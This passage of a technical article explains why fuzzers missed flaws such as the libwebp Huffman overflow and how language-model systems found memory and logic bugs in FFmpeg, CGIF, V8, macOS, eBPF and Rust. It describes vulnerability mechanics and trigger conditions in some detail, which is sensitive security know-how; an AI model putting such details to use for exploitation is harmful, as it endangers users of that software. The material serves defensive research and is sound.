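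A set of lengths is valid if its codes account for every possible sequence of bits. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 are valid because half of all sequences begin with 0, a quarter with 10, and an eighth each with 110 and 111. If blue is missing, nothing accounts for sequences that begin with 111, so the set is invalid. Libwebp checked for this only after writing the table. An invalid set can need more than 410 entries in the last table, and the decoder then writes past the end of the buffer before it detects the mistake.

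This causes an overflow only if the earlier tables are also close to their maximum sizes. In one working example, the first four tables have the maximum size, and the fifth is invalid and has 414 entries. The total is 2,958 entries, four more than the buffer holds. If the first table were four entries smaller, all five would fit, and the decoder would safely reject the image. Hawkes found other combinations that write up to 400 bytes past the end of the buffer. Many inputs can therefore cause the overflow, but they are a tiny share of all possible inputs.

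NVD's *CVE-2023-5129*, a duplicate entry since withdrawn, gives a different explanation, that the calculated sizes left out the extra sections for long codes. That is hard to reconcile with a calculated size of 410, which is well above the 256 entries for the first eight bits. Hawkes also listed every valid set of lengths for the smallest table and found none that needed more than 410 entries. The sizes were right for valid tables, but the code checked validity too late. According to *Researching BLASTPASS*, the compression library Brotli had very similar code but was safe because it checked the lengths before building the table.

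### Trying to find it again

OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed libwebp's lossless decoder extensively. According to Mozilla's Firefox bug report, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, Mozilla's own fuzzer detected the overflow when Mozilla's developers gave it the malicious file, but it had never produced such a file. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code. Hawkes ran it for a while on the unfixed version, and it didn't find the flaw either.

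SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes a more determined attempt by the lead developer of AFL++. He fuzzed the last libwebp version before the fix, starting from five ordinary WebP images. The published commands start 16 copies of AFL++ with different settings. Some use CmpLog to copy values from comparisons, one splits comparisons into single bytes, one uses AddressSanitizer, and two use more detailed forms of coverage. He instrumented only functions he had identified on the way to the crash. He estimates that the experiment would otherwise have taken about a year of processor time.

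Three days of fuzzing produced no crash. AFL++ found the flaw only when given a seed that already contained two thirds of the necessary tables, and even then it took about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article reported a success, but a partly prepared file had accidentally got into the seeds.

A weakness of the experiment is that the article's list of instrumented functions leaves out `BuildHuffmanTable`, where the overflow happens, and the functions that directly call it. AFL++ may therefore have had little or no feedback from the code that builds the tables. But OSS-Fuzz had no such restriction and also failed. Failure is likely because, by SRLabs's estimate, the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without any help. Twenty bytes have about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible values, so even with many solutions the chance of hitting one is tiny.

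CmpLog can't help because the program never compares the input with the values needed to trigger the flaw. The program also has no edge that an input takes only when the tables are nearly full. Two of the seven existing harnesses crashed when given a malicious 236-byte file, so better harnesses wouldn't have solved the problem.

Hawkes suspects somebody found the flaw by reading the code. A careful reader would see that libwebp writes to the buffer without checking its size, and would then have to work out why the developers thought this was safe. Even with the fix to guide him and a lot of help from another researcher, Hawkes took about three working days to reproduce the flaw.

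### How much running a line tests it

The NSS and libwebp flaws are famous because fuzzing missed them, so they can't show how often fuzzing misses flaws in code it covers. Görz, Mathis and colleagues measured this in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2023) by planting 141,278 small faults in seven programs, such as "less than" changed to "greater than or equal to". AFL++ ran the altered code for 30.9 per cent of the faults, but detected only 28.3 per cent of those. With AddressSanitizer, it detected 34.2 per cent.

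More time made almost no difference. The researchers gave each fuzzer another 24 hours on each of 690 faults that the fuzzers had executed but not detected, and the fuzzers found three of them.

A fuzzer probably could not have noticed many of these faults. When Görz and colleagues examined 100 missed faults by hand, 84 changed what the program did but were unlikely to make it crash, 11 made no difference, and only 5 could cause a crash. The low detection rate therefore reflects the limits of the oracle more than the difficulty of triggering memory errors. The faults were also artificial, although the researchers could recreate 71 of 100 recent real vulnerabilities with the same kinds of change.

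Coverage is also a common way to compare fuzzers, on the assumption that a fuzzer that runs more code will find more bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that coverage and bug-finding have no fundamental connection, and that a large gain in coverage may bring only a negligible gain in bugs found. In *UNIFUZZ* (2020), most of the rank correlations between line coverage and the number of bugs found were below 0.60.

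In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran each of ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 programs, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 crash reports, which they traced to 235 different bugs. The average correlation between coverage and the number of bugs found was above 0.9. This is partly because they measured it over the course of each campaign, when both totals can only rise.

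The researchers ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs, and the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.5. Where two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one that did better on coverage did worse on bugs in some programs, usually 10 to 20 per cent of them.

One of the three researchers has since revised this account. In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues examined in *In Bugs We Trust?* whether bug counts are themselves a reliable measure. They split a set of test programs into two random halves and compared how the fuzzers ranked on each. They repeated this for thousands of splits, using the 2022 data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, and new runs on Magma.

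| How they ranked the fuzzers | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|
| By coverage on both halves | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs on both halves | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage on one half and bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's rank by bugs found can depend heavily on which programs are tested. On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one set of programs predicted its bug ranking on another set better than its bug ranking on the first set did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well. Noise in the bug counts therefore probably caused part of the disagreement in the 2022 study. The coverage figures may also have problems, since Holl, Weiß and Borgolte found flaws at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis that could affect the results.

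Coverage thus appears to be a reasonable way to choose between two fuzzers, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular piece of code is safe. In the 2022 study, fuzzers covered most of the branches they would ever reach within the first 15 minutes but kept finding bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with random testing in which more than half the bugs appeared while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 per cent.

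### Richer feedback and what it costs

If edge coverage discards inputs that are getting closer to a flaw, an obvious remedy is to record more about each run. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) gives the example of JavaScript engines, where some flaws require very deep recursion, in which a function calls itself many times. An input that recurses more deeply may reach no new code, in which case the fuzzer doesn't save it.

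AFL++ already has several more detailed signals. One records which functions called the current one, much like Ormandy's stack coverage. Another, NGRAM, records a sequence of recent jumps instead of a single jump. *Execution Divergence Graphs* (2026) proposes deriving feedback from traces of the whole run.

Each of these takes computing time. Ormandy's first version of stack coverage was too slow to be practical until he optimized it heavily. Detailed signals also make more inputs look new, so the corpus grows and the fuzzer has less time for each seed.

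The extra information can also get lost later. SRLabs reports that OSS-Fuzz merges its fuzzers' results using libFuzzer, which detects less coverage than AFL++ does. Each merge discards 10 to 20 per cent of the coverage AFL++ found.

Another approach is to concentrate on code with sanitizer checks, where something could go wrong. According to Böhme and colleagues, Österlund and colleagues showed that a fuzzer that does this outperforms existing fuzzers. The checks help a fuzzer choose where to look, but a check on a memory write runs the same way whether the write is far from the end of the buffer or right next to it.

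To guide a fuzzer towards the libwebp flaw, the signal would have to include the total size of the tables. The fuzzer could then save every input that produced a larger total than before. But a program has thousands of numbers that a fuzzer could try to increase, and a developer who suspects that this total can exceed its limit has almost found the flaw.

Even a fuzzer that tracked the total table size might not find the libwebp flaw. Hawkes watched that total while he changed the code lengths, and found their effects so tangled that they reminded him of a cryptographic hash. He then generated random code lengths, weighted to favor large tables. Some of the tables were quite large, but none exceeded the calculated maximum. He succeeded only after he understood how the developers had calculated that maximum and used the same method to fill the first four tables exactly.

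## FFmpeg, CGIF and V8: what language models and fuzzers each find

Hawkes suspected that somebody found the libwebp flaw by reading the code. Language models can now read code this way, and in 2026 they found serious flaws in software that fuzzers had tested for years.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic model that the company first released only to selected organizations. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Typically, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, and runs the program to test them. It can add debugging code or use a debugger, and it repeats the process until it has a working test case or no possible flaws left to test.

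Models and fuzzers both run the program, and they often use the same oracle. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer confirms them reliably. Their examples provide little evidence about flaws that break a program's rules without crashing it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers those flaws and includes a benchmark of 21 bugs. Models and fuzzers differ mainly in how they choose inputs. A fuzzer alters an input that did something new, while a model can start from a suspicious line of code and work out what input would make it fail.

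### A video frame with 65,536 slices

Nearly every major video service relies on the FFmpeg library, and researchers have written whole papers on fuzzing such software. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

H.264 divides a frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups them into one or more slices. FFmpeg applies a filter that smooths the boundaries between macroblocks. The filter sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring macroblock, but only if both are in the same slice, so FFmpeg keeps a table of the slice number for each position in the frame.

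Each entry in the table has 16 bits. FFmpeg first sets every byte to 0xff, so an unused entry holds 65,535, a reserved value, or sentinel, meant to show that no slice owns that position. But FFmpeg counts slices with a 32-bit number and sets no limit on the count. Numbering starts at zero, so if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535.

When FFmpeg decodes a macroblock at the edge of the frame in that slice, it looks up the adjacent position, which lies outside the frame. The entry there is still 65,535, which matches the slice number, so FFmpeg treats the nonexistent neighbor as real and writes outside the memory it reserved.

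The sentinel dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added the H.264 decoder. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when they reorganized the code. The flaw is a good example of what fuzzers miss, but an attacker can write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this into a working attack.

AFL's feedback may explain why fuzzing missed it, although this is an inference, not a test result. AFL's top hit-count bucket starts at 128, so AFL can't distinguish a frame with 60,000 slices from one with 200. Even if the fuzzer doubled the number of slices with every change, it would need nine doublings to get from 128 to 65,536, and only the last would make a visible difference. In NSS, a fuzzer could in principle have made a signature too long by changing a length, but the FFmpeg file has to contain all the slices, because FFmpeg counts them as they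 arrive.

Value copying probably wouldn't help either, because the slice number is a running count that doesn't appear in the file. A reader who notices that one number has 16 bits and the other has 32 can calculate how many slices to make.

### An image that grows when compressed

Two months earlier, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. One was in CGIF, a GIF library whose developers had assumed that compressing an image never makes it larger.

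GIF uses a compression method called LZW. The encoder keeps a table of color sequences, which at first contains only the individual colors. At each step, it finds the longest sequence in the table that matches the next pixels and outputs one token for it. It then adds that sequence, extended by the next pixel, to the table. For the six pixels ABABAB, the encoder outputs four tokens, for A, B, AB and AB.

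If no pair of neighboring colors repeats, the encoder outputs one token per pixel and saves no space. In GIF, the table holds at most 4,096 entries. When it is full, the encoder can output a "clear" token and start a new table. That token doesn't stand for any pixel, so the output can be longer than the input. In CGIF, the extra data ran past the end of the buffer.

Such an image is surprisingly hard to make by accident. In a simplified case, the buffer has room for exactly one token per pixel and the image has 256 colors. The table has room for 3,838 new sequences. There are 65,536 possible pairs of colors, so when the table holds *k* pairs, the next random pair has about a *k*/65,536 chance of already being in it. Adding up these chances as the table fills gives about 110 repeats, so even an image of pure noise would save about 110 tokens for every clear token the encoder added.

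Someone who understands LZW can instead arrange the pixels so that no pair occurs twice. Opus 4.6 worked out that a full table would make the output grow and produced an image that proved it. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues point out that, as with NSS, tests could run every line and branch in CGIF without exposing the flaw.

### Working backwards from a suspicious line

A fuzzer would have trouble even reaching the flaw that Opus 4.6 found in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The model searched the source code for functions that programmers often misuse and found several calls to `strcat` in a row. This C function appends one string to another without checking that there is room for it. In OpenSC, the combined string could overflow its buffer.

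Existing fuzzers had rarely run that line because an input has to satisfy many conditions to reach it. A fuzzer has to get past those checks one after another, usually without any sign that the code behind them deserves more attention than the rest. The model picked out the dangerous line first and then worked out how to reach it. Driller's solver can also calculate inputs that pass difficult checks, but it targets any new edge and doesn't prioritize lines that look unsafe.

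In the project history of GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, the model found a change that had fixed a security problem. It looked for other calls to the same function, found one where the problem remained, and made a file that crashed the program. Past fixes are useful evidence of where similar mistakes may be, but AFL's feedback comes only from running the current program.

Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing first in both OpenSC and GhostScript, and the fuzzing found nothing. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, since a brief attempt is unlikely to find much in software that others have fuzzed for years. It also shows that the model could change its approach when one method failed.

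Anthropic chose these three cases to show the strengths of its models. Its overall results are less selective. By February, Anthropic had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software with Opus 4.6. It also regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and grades the worst crash from each on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades and a handful in the next two, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

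So the three examples are not isolated successes. But these projects had already been through years of fuzzing, and their developers had fixed thousands of the bugs it found. A model that searches afterwards can find only the bugs that remain. A fair comparison would require both methods to search the same new code at about the same time.

### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep

Google has done this with V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 also runs WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. V8 translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs, and a mistake in that translation can let a malicious web page corrupt memory.

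Google's fuzzer for V8 is called Fuzzilli. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *FUZZILLI*, designed it to find flaws in these compilers. A fuzzer that alters the text of a JavaScript program at random mostly produces programs that V8 rejects as invalid. Fuzzilli instead works in its own simple language and translates the result into JavaScript. An example that Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, gives in this language corresponds to the following program:

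```js
function f(a) {
    return [a, a, a].slice(1);
}
f(13.37);
```

In Fuzzilli's language, creating the array, loading the number 1 and calling `slice` are separate instructions. The fuzzer can replace the number or call a different method without leaving a bracket unclosed. It still chooses changes without regard to what the program is for, but experts have built a lot of knowledge about JavaScript into the changes it can make. Few programs have a fuzzer this specialized, so Fuzzilli is a harder comparison for a language model than plain AFL.

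Big Sleep is Google's system for finding bugs with a language model. Project Zero (2024) introduced it by reporting a flaw it had found in SQLite, a widely used database, that both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed. One motive for the project was that attackers kept exploiting bugs that closely resembled ones developers had already fixed, and fuzzing was not catching them.

### Six months on the same engine

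Groß, who leads V8's security team and helped create Fuzzilli, compared the two systems on reports from April to September 2026. Both search newly added code automatically. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts on a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes, and writes a test case for any bug it finds. As Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, shows, the winner depends on what one counts:

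| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 441 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities and actionable | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row, but its count includes many problems with how V8 was configured or connected to other software. In one, a mechanism that should have blocked unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Groß considers these real problems, but most have little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes nearly four fifths of Big Sleep's reports and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

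Many of Fuzzilli's remaining reports were apparently duplicates. ClusterFuzz groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, so one bug can produce two reports if the chains differ slightly. On May 11, for example, it filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test case no longer crashed V8. Groß thinks a developer had fixed the same bug under another report. He therefore counted a report as actionable only if at least one fix referred to it and nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behavior.

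This last filter removed 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports and 50 of Big Sleep's 95, leaving 37 and 45. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. The gap could easily be chance. If each of the 82 remaining reports were equally likely to come from either system, the two totals would differ by eight or more over 40 per cent of the time.

Only about 25 per cent of the specific bugs overlapped. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug reported by one system before the other can find it. He therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both systems could find roughly 60 per cent of them, which leaves about 40 per cent that only one could find.

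### Bugs that only one of them finds

One of Big Sleep's earlier finds, CVE-2025-10892, resembles the FFmpeg flaw. Maglev, one of V8's compilers, stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits. When a JavaScript generator function pauses, V8 saves all its local variables, and each one counts as an input. A generator with about 65,534 local variables made the number too large for 16 bits.

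*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) used that bug to find a similar one in Turboshaft, another part of V8's compiler. Their tool, AFuzz, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an old bug report. The model works out the cause, looks for places where the same mistake could occur, and writes programs to test them.

Turboshaft also used a 16-bit field to store how many inputs an operation has. An operation that merges several branches has one input for each branch. WebAssembly has an instruction that jumps to one of many listed targets, but V8 limits the list to 65,520 entries, which is just too few to overflow the field. AFuzz put one such instruction in each half of an if–else statement, gave each a list of 33,000 entries, and pointed every entry to the same place. The merging operation then had 66,000 inputs, which V8 recorded as 464. Later stages of the compiler relied on the smaller number and could access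 memory out of bounds.

AFL-style feedback would do little to guide a fuzzer from a thousand branches to 66,000. Starting from the old bug's test case probably wouldn't help either, because it is a JavaScript function with thousands of variables, while the new bug's test case is a WebAssembly program with thousands of jumps. The bugs involve the same kind of mistake, but their test cases have almost no text or structure in common.

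In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Some made V8 give a wrong answer without crashing. On two types of processor, for example, V8 rounded a number by adding 0.5 and then rounding down. This fails for 0.49999999999999994 because the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1, so V8 returned 1 instead of 0. AFuzz could catch such errors because it also treated results that break the JavaScript standard as evidence of a bug.

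The list also includes two race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. One was a duplicate, and the other appears only with an experimental setting. In a 2023 talk, Groß and Smith said that concurrency bugs of this kind were still hard to detect by fuzzing.

Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours, and it covered 17.85 per cent of the code and found no bugs. This is weak evidence of what Fuzzilli can find, because Google runs it on many machines all year and the easy bugs were already gone. Google's runs found 37 actionable vulnerabilities in six months, largely by testing new code as it arrived.

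Groß's results show that Fuzzilli finds some vulnerabilities that Big Sleep misses. A plausible explanation is that a fuzzer can try millions of combinations of features, including ones that look harmless in the source code, while a model tests only the combinations it identifies as suspicious. The two approaches can also find the same bug. V8's fuzzers found one of the AFuzz bugs a day before Park and Yun reported it. A V8 developer still thanked them for the report because it explained the cause, whereas the fuzzers had supplied only a crash.

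### Will models replace fuzzers?

One argument for replacing fuzzers with language models is that models find many flaws in code that has already been fuzzed. Pancake, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, had fuzzed his code with AddressSanitizer for years and fixed everything that an OpenAI scanner had reported earlier in 2026. He then received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) says he could test every one and spotted no false positives.

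The V8 results are stronger evidence, because Big Sleep did at least as well as a fuzzer that experts built for JavaScript engines. Language models are also improving quickly, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shows. If the higher overlap estimate is right, models can already find many of the vulnerabilities that Fuzzilli finds.

But nobody fuzzed radare2 again after pancake fixed the 372 bugs, so the case can't show whether a fuzzer would have found bugs the model missed. In V8, where both systems searched the same new code, each found vulnerabilities that the other missed. Groß concludes that the approaches are still complementary and recommends using both.

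Low overlap alone doesn't prove that language models and fuzzers find different kinds of bugs. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the company Echo in which three language models searched the same three open-source projects. After removing false positives and duplicates, Echo had 121 potential issues. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by only one model each. Models that work in much the same way can therefore produce very different lists of bugs.

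Repeating a search with the same model can also give different results. Park and Yun took the starting points that had led to 21 bugs and ran AFuzz five more times from each. At the best setting, it found the same bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, and found 15 of the 21 bugs at least once. Big Sleep might therefore find some of the vulnerabilities that only Fuzzilli reported if it tried again. Fuzzing is random too, so another Fuzzilli run might find some that only Big Sleep reported.

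Bugs like those in FFmpeg, CGIF and Turboshaft are stronger evidence for a difference in kind, because the code suggests why more runs would help so little. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* supports this with a test on 54 vulnerabilities in Java programs. The fuzzer Jazzer triggered eight of them, however much computing power it had. Gondar, which adds language models to Jazzer, triggered 35 of the other 46. It uses one agent to reach the vulnerable code and another to work out how to trigger the flaw. Without the first agent, Gondar reached 29 vulnerabilities instead of 42, and without the second it triggered 18 instead of 37. These figures don't show how many vulnerabilities the language models would have triggered without Jazzer.

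Models also benefit from the bugs that fuzzers have already found. AFuzz's starting points came from Chromium's public bug tracker, where ClusterFuzz files its reports. AFuzz found two bugs in three trials without old bugs to learn from, compared with nine on roughly the same budget when it had them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model would find fewer bugs in a project with no such history.

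Developers are increasingly combining language models with fuzzers. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which models pick out suspicious code and a coverage-guided fuzzer helps test it. The system found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark and 41 new ones in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system that analyzes the code, writes the tests and sorts the results by itself. At the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, developers presented a model that writes seed programs for syzkaller, aimed at parts of the Linux kernel that the fuzzer rarely reaches.

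A new harness can be enough to find a vulnerability that earlier fuzzing missed. Google (2024) had a language model write a harness for cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format. The new harness exposed a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness was already fuzzing.

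## Logic bugs: when nothing crashes

A better harness exposes a flaw only if the program then fails in a way the oracle can detect. Many flaws cause no such failure. Suppose a company's website lets customers download their invoices, and this function decides whether to allow a request:

```c
int may_read(struct user *u, struct invoice *inv) {
    if (!u->logged_in)
        return 0;      // refuse
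    return 1;          // allow
}
```

The last line should allow the request only if the customer owns the invoice (`inv->owner == u->id`). As it stands, anyone with an account can read everybody's invoices. This is a logic bug, a flaw in which the program breaks a rule it should keep, usually without crashing.

If a site lets any logged-in customer open any invoice, a fuzzer would trigger the bug almost at once. With 100 customers who have one invoice each, a fuzzer that picks a logged-in customer and an invoice at random requests somebody else's invoice 99 per cent of the time. But every run ends normally and accesses only the memory it is allowed to, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing. AFL doesn't save most of these inputs, because they reach no new code.

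The libwebp overflow was the reverse. AddressSanitizer would have reported it immediately, but OSS-Fuzz never produced an image that caused it. There the search couldn't get to the flaw, whereas in the invoice example it gets there constantly and receives no sign that it has arrived. More machines, better seeds or a solver may help a search that can't get there. They do nothing for the invoice bug, which needs one extra line before `return 1`:

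```c
assert(inv->owner == u->id);
```

An assertion stops the program if its condition is false, so the fuzzer would now report a crash within a few runs.

Developers who know of an input that triggers a flaw can test whether the search or the oracle is at fault by giving that input to the fuzzer, as Mozilla did with the malicious WebP file. If the fuzzer reports the flaw, the oracle works and the search failed to find a triggering input. A request for somebody else's invoice would produce no report, because the oracle doesn't detect that kind of flaw.

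No general tool can supply the missing line. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from arbitrary ones specific to one program, such as the rule that each voter can vote only once. Anthropic's no-crash proofs for OSS-Fuzz harnesses mostly concern universal properties, and such a proof would succeed for `may_read`.

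Often nobody has written down the arbitrary rules a program must obey. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) described this obstacle and proposed inferring the rules from the code itself. For example, if a function reads memory through a pointer, its programmer must have believed the pointer was not null. If the function then checks whether the pointer is null, the programmer must have believed it could be. These beliefs conflict, so the code probably contains a mistake, and a tool can detect the conflict without knowing what the function is for.

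### Twenty-one old bugs

Language models can infer many more kinds of rule because they can also use names, comments and general knowledge of what such software does. In December 2026, Anthropic published an experiment testing how well this works. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the Rust PNG library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from Brotli.

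*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the researchers tested the model. They gave it the source code from before the fix, but not the fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the grader scored them after the run ended. A run succeeded if the code before and after the fix gave different results for the same input. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if at least one run succeeded.

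They tested four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the program always keeps a rule, and any step it can't justify points to a possible bug. No proof checker verifies the argument.
- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for a fuzzer to use as its oracle.
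- In model-driven symbolic execution, the model directs an engine that solves for inputs.

In the blind trials the model had to work out the rule from the source code. In the informed trials the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found, rule withheld | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
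| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed, 13 suspected |

The model identified the 13 suspected bugs in the last row by reading the code during the symbolic execution trial. The engine confirmed only two of them.

Knowing the rule helped the two methods based on reading. Code review's score nearly doubled, and the proofs found all 21 bugs instead of 8. Much of the difficulty in finding these bugs is therefore in working out what the program should do.

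Fuzzing found only one more bug, which is harder to explain if a missing oracle was its only problem. The model may have turned the rules into poor checks, or the checks may have been fine but the fuzzer seldom produced an input that violated them. An assertion reports a violation but gives the fuzzer no feedback when an input comes close to one. Many of the 21 bugs may therefore both lack an oracle and be hard to trigger, unlike the invoice bug, which almost any request triggers.

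### Newer models and remembered bugs

The researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Opus 5.5 found 13.

Part of this improvement may come from memorization, since the bugs and their fixes were public and could have been in the models' training data. To check, the team asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that the newer models had memorized some of them, so their blind scores overestimate what they would find in unfamiliar code.

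The bugs outside the benchmark are better evidence on this point. Across all models and methods, the runs found 316 other bugs in the same old versions of the software. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. Nobody had described those 127, so a model couldn't have reproduced them from its training data, although developers may still reject some of them.

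### New bugs in macOS, Caliptra, Linux and Rust

Anthropic also used code review and informal proofs to look for unknown bugs in other software. Through code review, it found a flaw in DesktopServicesHelper, a program with full administrator rights that assists the macOS Finder. Any local user could exploit the flaw to change who owned a system file and then take over the machine. Apple attributed the flaw, CVE-2026-43783, to a race condition and fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6, released on July 27 (*About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6*, 2026). Antipov notes that new hardware protections for memory don't stop this kind of attack, since the attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory.

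Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips, had a flaw that also depended on timing. The module checks firmware before loading it, but an attacker could swap the firmware between the check and the load (CVE-2026-11835). The chip could then run unchecked firmware even if the check worked correctly.

The proof method was especially productive on the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, and the verifier first checks that each program can't access memory it shouldn't. Claude found more than a hundred cases where the verifier's analysis was unsound. One of them, CVE-2026-98041, had existed since 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges.

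That flaw came from a rule that the verifier applied too broadly. A valid pointer is never zero, so the verifier can ignore code that runs only if the pointer equals zero. But it applied the same rule to comparisons of only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit pointer. Those bits can all be zero in a valid pointer, such as 0xffff888100000000. The code that the verifier ignored can then run, and it can contain a dangerous memory read. The verifier approves the unsafe program without crashing, so a fuzzer that checks the verifier only for crashes misses the mistake.

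Claude found several dozen ways to break the Rust compiler's guarantee that code without the keyword `unsafe` never accesses invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line example. The program takes a reference to an element of a two-dimensional array. While calculating the element's second index, it moves the inner array elsewhere and frees it, which leaves the reference pointing at freed memory. The compiler should reject this program but has accepted it since April 2019, and the bug was still open on December 3.

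Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust developers to check the example before he filed it. Other candidates are still waiting for the same check, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports. Rust's maintainers already had about 178 similar compiler problems open.

### How much the benchmark can bear

The sample is only 21 bugs, and 17 of them come from two projects. The difference between 11 bugs for code review and 8 for proofs could easily be due to chance. The scores also overstate the performance of unreliable methods. A method that finds a particular bug in one run out of three has a 70 per cent chance of being credited with it after three runs.

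The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. With 1,000 inputs per run, a model might succeed by luck. That probably didn't happen often, because fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials with the same number of inputs.

The fuzzing result is the hardest to generalize because the experiment included nothing like OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes projects every day for years. Google runs a specialized fuzzer continuously on V8, and Groß found that it roughly tied with the language model there. However, crashes reveal V8's bugs much more reliably than they reveal the 21 bugs in this benchmark.

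The limit on submissions also takes away the fuzzer's main advantage. A fast fuzzer produces 1,000 inputs in a fraction of a second, so after a longer run someone or something must choose which 1,000 to submit. Choosing well requires a way to recognize a violation, which a fuzzer lacks when it hasn't been given the rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model that reads code can find logic bugs without an oracle, but poor evidence about how a long fuzzing campaign with a carefully written oracle would perform.

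The grader runs a single input on two versions of a program and compares the results. This suits a database or an image decoder, but flaws that depend on timing, like those in macOS and Caliptra, would be hard to include in such a benchmark.

### Assertions inside a browser

People wrote rules for fuzzers to check long before language models could. One way to give a fuzzer such rules is to add assertions to the program, as in the invoice example. In *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) did this for site isolation, one of the main security mechanisms in web browsers.

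A browser with site isolation handles each website in a separate, restricted process called a renderer. If a malicious page takes over its renderer, it still can't read the cookies of the user's bank, because those belong to another site. This works only if the browser's central process keeps track of which renderer belongs to which site. A mistake in that record can let an attacker steal data or run scripts on other sites' pages without crashing the browser.

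It is hard to tell from the outside whether a browser has made such a mistake, because a page with the wrong data in it looks like any other page. Drescher therefore made small changes to the browser itself, where the necessary information is available, and added two sets of checks for rules that should hold in every run. He called them the leak sanitizer and the process sanitizer. Combined with a fuzzer aimed at unusual navigation and communication between sites, they detected four site-isolation bugs in Chrome and Firefox.

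Like AddressSanitizer, Drescher's checks turn a silent error into a visible one. But Drescher had to understand site isolation to write them, and they don't help find unrelated errors, such as those in how a browser displays fonts. The fuzzer was also necessary, because an assertion fires only when an input breaks its rule.

### Two programs, one input

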